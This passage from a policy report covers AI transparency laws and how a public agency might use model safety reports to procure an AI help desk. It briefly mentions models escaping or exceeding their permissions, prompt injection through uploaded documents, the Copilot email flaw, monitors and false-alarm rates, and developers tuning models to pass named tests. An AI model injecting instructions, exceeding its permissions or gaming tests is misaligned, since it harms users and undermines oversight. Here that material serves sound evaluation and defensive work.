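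SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all address developers' internal use of their models, and Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a guide that developers could follow to meet all three. They recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should give indicators of the main risks, describe the safeguards and argue that the model is safe to use. Developers would send some details only to regulators, especially those about insider threats, because publishing a company's security weaknesses would help attackers exploit them.

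Linking reports to new models would work much better than a fixed calendar. New York currently tells large developers to file their internal-use summaries with DIGIT within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If a developer started using a model internally on 1 January and released it on 12 February, its summary for that quarter would not be due until 30 April, 17 weeks after internal use began and 11 weeks after the release. The law allows other reasonable schedules, so DIGIT could ask developers to report before they give a new model to more than a small test team.

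The laws also call for summaries of the developer's assessments, which may not cover what officials most need to know. A useful summary would state how many staff can use the model, which systems it can change without a person's approval, how the company monitors it and how often it has exceeded its permissions. California's experts would add the computing power developers use to automate AI research. Those figures would help officials notice when a company was handing much more of its work to models.

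In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model before release, and a court may eventually have to decide. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could investigate after an escape but would have weaker grounds to demand safeguards that might have prevented it.

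### Should the law prescribe one format?

The main arguments for a common format are that it would reduce costs and make results easier to compare. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a developer preparing five different packages of evidence because every regulator has its own template. He proposes a standard summary that lists the model version, the evaluators' access to it, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the types of harm covered and the known limitations. An official in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether a test done for the EU was good enough, instead of paying for another one. Smaller countries would benefit most, since they can't easily run their own tests.

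The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument about developers' safety frameworks, and expects harmonised approaches to allow meaningful comparisons between companies. Its members would save money if governments agreed on one set of requirements, and they might also prefer requirements close to their current practices. These interests give regulators a reason to write the format themselves, with advice from the companies.

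Opponents worry that governments would set the rules before anyone knows how to test these models well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and found that its most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. If a law had required a test of the known injection attacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, developers would still have to report it even though recent models get almost perfect scores.

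A prescribed format can encourage box-ticking. Most model descriptions on Hugging Face had some text, but hardly any contained useful information. If the law named a specific test, developers would also have a stronger reason to tune their models to it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. They see companies' reports partly as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. SB 53's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law.

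The strongest criticism of this approach is that SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation made that point a year before the Carnegie report, and California's experts effectively agreed six days after it, when they recommended state standards and compulsory testing. Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and that SB 53 should not be the final law. Their disagreement with the critics is therefore more about how much to leave to companies in the meantime than about whether to verify. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports, though this doesn't refute their argument.

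Concern about immature methods is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests or pass marks, but a much weaker reason not to require basic facts about whichever test the developer chose. However primitive the test, the developer knows which version it tested, which safeguards were on and how many attempts it made. A useless required field wastes a few lines until the regulator removes it, whereas developers may spend years training models to pass a useless required test.

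In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on their experience of corporate reporting on climate and human rights. They recommend standard topics and formats so that readers can compare companies over time, but add that investors, governments and researchers need different information. A developer could serve both purposes by writing one record of each test and using it for a public summary, a confidential report to the AI Office and a quarterly summary for New York.

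Regulators would have to choose the core fields carefully and revise them regularly, because it is easy to miss one. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the four things a New York incident report has to include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. The list has no separate field for the model's name and version, so an official looking for every incident involving the same model would have to read all the descriptions, and could still miss some if developers hadn't identified the model.

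## How procurement teams use the reports

Buyers can refuse to sign a contract until a developer hands over evidence, but unlike the AI Office, they can't order the developer to do so. They have the most influence before they sign, so they need to decide early what they want to know.

Suppose a public benefits agency wants an AI help desk to answer the public's questions. The agency, vendors and figures in this example are invented, but the purchasing rules and guides are real.

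### Describe the use and the likely misuse

The agency expects 200,000 conversations a month. The help desk will explain the rules, read uploaded documents, and tell people the status of their claim once they have proved their identity. It won't decide who gets a benefit.

Someone might try to see another person's claim, ask how to fake evidence for their own, or upload a document containing hidden instructions. Pranksters may try to get an offensive reply and post it online. Some people with money troubles may mention suicide, and although they aren't misusing the help desk, a bad answer could do more harm than a prank.

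How the agency describes the use can also affect which contract it needs. A group of European public buyers, backed by the European Commission, publishes model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, and a lighter version is for the rest. A system that assesses whether people qualify for essential public benefits is high-risk, while one that only explains the rules generally isn't. If the agency later let the help desk assess claims, it would need to revisit both the contract and the tests. The model clauses cover only AI-specific matters, so buyers still need an ordinary contract for payment and liability.

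### Choose the results that matter

The agency could start with the vulnerability profile shown earlier, which has rows for cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. Fraud is closest to its concerns, but nobody tested the model on fraud with an attacker who adapts to it. The profile has no rows for personal data or hidden instructions. The agency should ask for those missing results and give little weight to the low failure rate on biological weapons.

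The agency shouldn't ignore the other rows completely. A help desk that will discuss any subject gives the public free access to a general-purpose model, including people who have no interest in benefits. The agency can reduce this problem by requiring the vendor to limit the help desk to relevant questions and then testing whether the limit holds.

Buyers also have to decide which kind of mistake is worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool. One company may want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another may care more about filtering out unqualified ones, so they need different measures of success.

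The help desk has a similar trade-off between stopping attackers and serving everyone else. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary conversations, it will turn away about 2,000 people a month. The agency should therefore ask both how often the product gives harmful answers and how often it refuses legitimate questions.

### Ask every vendor for the same evidence

If each vendor chooses its own test, a procurement team can't compare the results. The team should send every vendor the same form, with fields for the minimum set of numbers for a safeguard test and for the model version, safeguards, test harness and grader. It should also set the number of attempts and define what counts as a successful attack. Ideally, one outside tester would run the same test on every product, because results from different attacks aren't comparable even when vendors report them on the same form.

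Vendors may instead offer an AILuminate grade, which covers general hazards in a chat system, or a SOC 2 report, which covers the supplier's own controls. Either could be useful, but neither would show whether a stranger can get the help desk to reveal someone else's claim.

US federal agencies already have to ask vendors for some documentation. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal purchasing policy, issued memorandum M-26-04 to apply an executive order requiring that the language models agencies buy be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

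The Department of Defense followed in October 2026 with templates for its own purchases. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors may have to provide an acceptable use policy, model or system documentation, user resources, and a way to report outputs that appear to break the principles. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards.

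The rules give federal buyers a reason to read model cards, since a card could meet part of this request. But the rules are meant to check truthfulness and political neutrality, so a vendor could send a thorough evaluation of political bias and nothing about fraud or personal data. The help desk agency would have to name the misuse tests it wants, because a general request for "evaluations" may not get them.

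### Check that the tested product is the one on sale

Many vendors build their products on another company's model and attach that company's system card to their bid. The card's results may come from a different model version, a higher reasoning effort or stronger filters than the vendor's product uses. For example, a help desk built on Claude Opus 5 may not use the protections that stopped every attack in Anthropic's browser tests.

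The agency should ask the vendor to list every difference between the tested product and the one it is selling. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that under M-26-04, a vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose controls it has added, such as system prompts, filters and further training. With this information, a buyer can see which of the developer's results still apply and ask for new tests where they don't.

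Some vendors won't be able to answer all of a buyer's questions about a model. According to the Defense Department's templates, the information a contractor has will depend on its place in the supply chain and its relationship with the model's developer. It is therefore reasonable for buyers to accept different documents from different vendors, but not less evidence about the finished product, since any vendor can test that itself.

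### Set minimum requirements before comparing prices

The agency expects 0.1% of conversations to be hostile, or 200 a month. If attackers succeed in 5% of those, there will be 10 successful attacks a month. If they succeed in 0.5%, there will be one.

The agency decides that it can tolerate three failures a month, a rate of 1.5%. It will reject any product whose test results can't rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. It publishes this rule before the bids arrive so that nobody can relax it later to fit a cheap offer.

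Four vendors submit results. Each test is a whole conversation in which the attacker gets ten tries.

| Vendor | Successful attacks in the test | Successes a month at that rate | Most successes a month that the test can't rule out | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 600 | 10 | 13 | $18,000 |
| B | 3 of 600 | 1 | 2.6 | $24,000 |
| C | 0 of 300 | 0 | 2 | $31,000 |
| D | 0 of 40 | 0 | 14 | $15,000 |

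Vendors B and C meet the requirement. C had no failures in 300 tests, but that only shows that its true failure rate is probably below about 1%, which still allows two failures a month.

D also had no failures, but with only 40 tests its true failure rate could be as high as 7.2%. That is slightly above the highest rate consistent with A's 30 failures. The agency has good evidence that A is too easy to attack but very little evidence about D, so it should allow a larger test of D before rejecting it.

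If the agency had awarded points for price and for the observed failure rate, D would have won easily because it had the lowest price and a perfect safety score. A minimum requirement based on the upper limit prevents this and also stops a vendor like A from making up for poor safety with a low price.

The agency can now choose between B and C on price and quality of service. A product with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time, so C's clean result is weak evidence that it is safer than B, and probably not worth another $7,000 a month.

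### How the estimate can fail

The agency can only guess the share of hostile conversations until the help desk opens. If the share is 1% rather than 0.1%, B will have ten successful attacks a month instead of one. The agency could improve its guess by looking at messages to its existing website or asking other agencies that run chatbots.

The estimate also assumes that attackers act separately. If someone posts a working prompt on a popular forum, thousands of people might try it in a day, and most would succeed. The agency can't predict such a surge from a monthly average. It needs a quick way to block a prompt or switch the help desk off, and enough staff to take over urgent questions.

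A failure rate that is multiplied by a number of conversations must be measured per conversation. If B's 0.5% were instead the success rate for a single attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts in each conversation would succeed in about 4.9% of conversations, and the agency's estimate would be too low by a factor of about ten.

Test attackers may also be less skilled or less patient than real ones, or use different methods. Fraudsters who can make money from the help desk will probably try harder than a contractor working through a list of prompts. If the agency doubts that the test attacks were realistic, it should treat the estimate as a minimum.

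Ordinary conversations can go wrong too. The help desk will have 199,800 of them a month, and if one in 10,000 produces a harmful answer, that makes about 20 a month. That would be twice the number of successful attacks on A, so a buyer who tests only hostile requests could miss the larger problem.

Even if all the assumptions are right, the number of successful attacks will vary from month to month. With an average of one a month, about 37% of months will have none and 26% will have two or more. A first month with no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that the agency chose well.

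Finally, the estimate counts every success equally, even though an offensive poem is embarrassing and revealing someone's address to a violent former partner could get that person killed. The agency should set a separate, stricter limit for personal data, though no affordable test could show that the failure rate is practically zero. Having ordinary software check the user's identity before the model receives any record is much safer, because the model can't reveal an address it doesn't have.

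### Test the complete application

A model-level profile describes how the model behaves with the tester's instructions, tools and data. A vendor that uses the model to build a help desk will change most of these, so the failure rates may rise or fall.

The same instructions can help one model much more than another, as the written policy did in OpenAI's simulated workplaces. A buyer therefore can't apply a standard correction for the instructions' effect. Telling a model to resolve every caller's problem might make it less willing to refuse, while telling it to discuss only benefits might block many attacks.

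Connecting a model to data and tools creates failures that a test of the model alone can't measure. A model with no access to claims can't leak them, so its developer's test results won't include such leaks. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw depended on the assistant's access to both incoming email and internal data. The help desk will have similar access if it reads uploaded documents and can look up claims.

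Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples are harmless, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023. If a vendor has trained the model on old help desk conversations to make it sound friendlier, the developer's safeguard results may no longer apply.

An application can also be safer than its model. Attackers can do much less with a help desk that can only look up a claim and quote official guidance than with a general assistant. The developer's profile still helps the agency choose which models to consider and which weaknesses to investigate, but the agency has to test the finished product before opening it to the public.

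The measurement network advises evaluators to imitate real use as closely as practical. For a customer-facing application, this includes the prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. The agency could fill a private copy of the help desk with invented claims and have testers play ordinary users, confused users and attackers. They should upload documents with hidden instructions, hold long conversations and use the languages the public uses. They should also check the logs, because the help desk could open the wrong claim without any sign of it in the reply.

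Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a starter kit for this kind of test, covering complete applications built on language models. The measurement network recommends it for more detail on matching tests to an organisation's aims. The kit's 2025 consultation draft covered four risks: invented information, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. All four apply to the help desk. For example, a wrong statement about who can claim could cost someone months of income, and a jailbreak test would not detect it.

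Buyers will probably need to write some of the test themselves. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations using AI applications with specialist testers, found that ready-made test data rarely suited a particular application. A public benchmark won't contain the buying agency's rules or the questions people most often get wrong.

### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

US federal agencies can use a shared platform called USAi to try models before buying them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the platform and describes it as a free evaluation suite with tools for chat, coding and summarising documents. Agencies can compare systems and use dashboards to track performance and use.

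In March 2026, GSA and CAISI signed an agreement to improve testing on the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists two main kinds of planned resource: guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring how well they work afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two organisations also promise checklists that other agencies can use for their own purchases.

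The guidelines and checklists would be useful to a small agency that has no testing team. But the two announcements only describe plans, and neither gives a release date. The Associated Press has reported that CAISI stopped publishing its research, so agencies shouldn't delay their own tests while waiting for the checklists.

A trial on USAi would also do little to test whether the help desk's model can be tricked into revealing someone's claim. Federal employees using a model for their own work will notice slow or unhelpful answers, but few will try to trick it. An agency buying a product for the public therefore has to add adversarial testing to the staff trial.

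### Put updates and incidents in the contract

A test measures the product as it is on the day of the test, but the agency may use the help desk for years. The vendor will probably replace the model in that time, and the model's developer may change the filters without consulting the agency.

GSA's new contract clause covers some of these changes. It took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and officials can add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which departs from its usual regulations and serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in a 6 November update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

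The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and the government's data goes into or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause excludes products in which the model is only incidental. The clause would almost certainly cover a federal version of the help desk, since it names chatbots.

The deadlines in the table come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The table also includes terms that the invented agency could add.

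| Event | Deadline in GSA's clause | Useful addition for the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor adds or replaces a model | 30 days' notice in advance | The new model must pass the original test before the switch |
| A material change weakens safeguards or performance | Notice within seven days | Notice before the change, except in an emergency |
| The model's developer withdraws it | Notice within five business days of the developer's announcement | Enough time to test the replacement |
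| An incident affects government data | Notice within 72 hours, then daily updates | The same deadline for serious harm that involves no data |

The help desk would have about 47 hostile conversations in seven days. If a change had removed most of its protection, dozens of them might succeed before the agency heard about it.

The incident deadline has a different gap because, according to Mondaq, it applies to incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If the help desk gave dangerous advice to a suicidal person, the vendor could argue that no data was affected. The agency should also define reportable incidents by the harm they cause, and require every report to include the model's exact version.

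Vendors that use another company's model remain responsible for these duties, according to Legal 500. They often depend on the developer to tell them about changes and incidents, so they need matching deadlines in their agreements with the developer. The help desk agency should ask to see those terms.

After each update, the agency could repeat 300 attack conversations and investigate if five or more succeed. If the true failure rate is still 0.5%, this rule will cause a false alarm about 2% of the time. It will almost certainly catch a rise to 5%, but it will catch a doubling to 1% only about 18% of the time, so the agency also has to monitor real conversations.

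Monitoring takes more work than buyers may expect. If an automated monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations, staff will have to read about 1,000 false alarms each month to find perhaps one successful attack. The contract should state who does this work and give the agency the necessary records. GSA's clause helps by requiring a summary of the steps a system records while reasoning, retrieving information or acting as an agent. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the vendor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

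The clause also lets the government run its own automated assessments, including for safety, and suspend use of a model at any time. The help desk agency would want both rights. It also needs to be able to switch vendors, or it may have to keep a product that has failed its tests. OMB's earlier memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, is meant to keep agencies from depending on one vendor, and GSA's clause requires vendors to help export government data in standard formats.

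Some of GSA's quality requirements would be hard to enforce. The final clause replaces more detailed rules on political neutrality with a provision that vendors make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) cites Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who describes the earlier requirement as technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the clause still lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase people could interpret very differently.

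A contract that promises only "robust safeguards" would have the same weakness. The help desk agency could instead require the vendor to meet the 1.5% limit on a named test after every update and to fix any failure by a deadline. If the vendor missed the deadline, the agency could end the contract. The vendor could still disagree about an individual answer, so the contract should also name an independent person to settle disputes.

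### Do buyers read model reports?

There is little published evidence on how often procurement teams read model reports or change a decision because of them. The closest studies, by Liang and colleagues and by Chae and colleagues, compared model cards with downloads. Neither observed a procurement team, and people who download a free model may care about different things than an agency that signs a contract.

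The arguments over GSA's clause also provide only limited, indirect evidence about whether agencies use the results of misuse tests to choose between products. Companies and advocacy groups raised reasonable objections to its rules on political neutrality, government data, foreign components and intellectual property. Will reports that vendors still have to provide documentation and testing methods related to the neutrality principles when the government asks. It is unknown whether officials will ask, or whether they will understand the answers.

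Agencies could find out at little cost which report fields affect their purchasing decisions and which ones nobody uses. For each purchase, they could record which test results the evaluators read, which questions they sent back to vendors and whether any vendor lost the contract because of the answers. A few dozen purchases would provide enough records.
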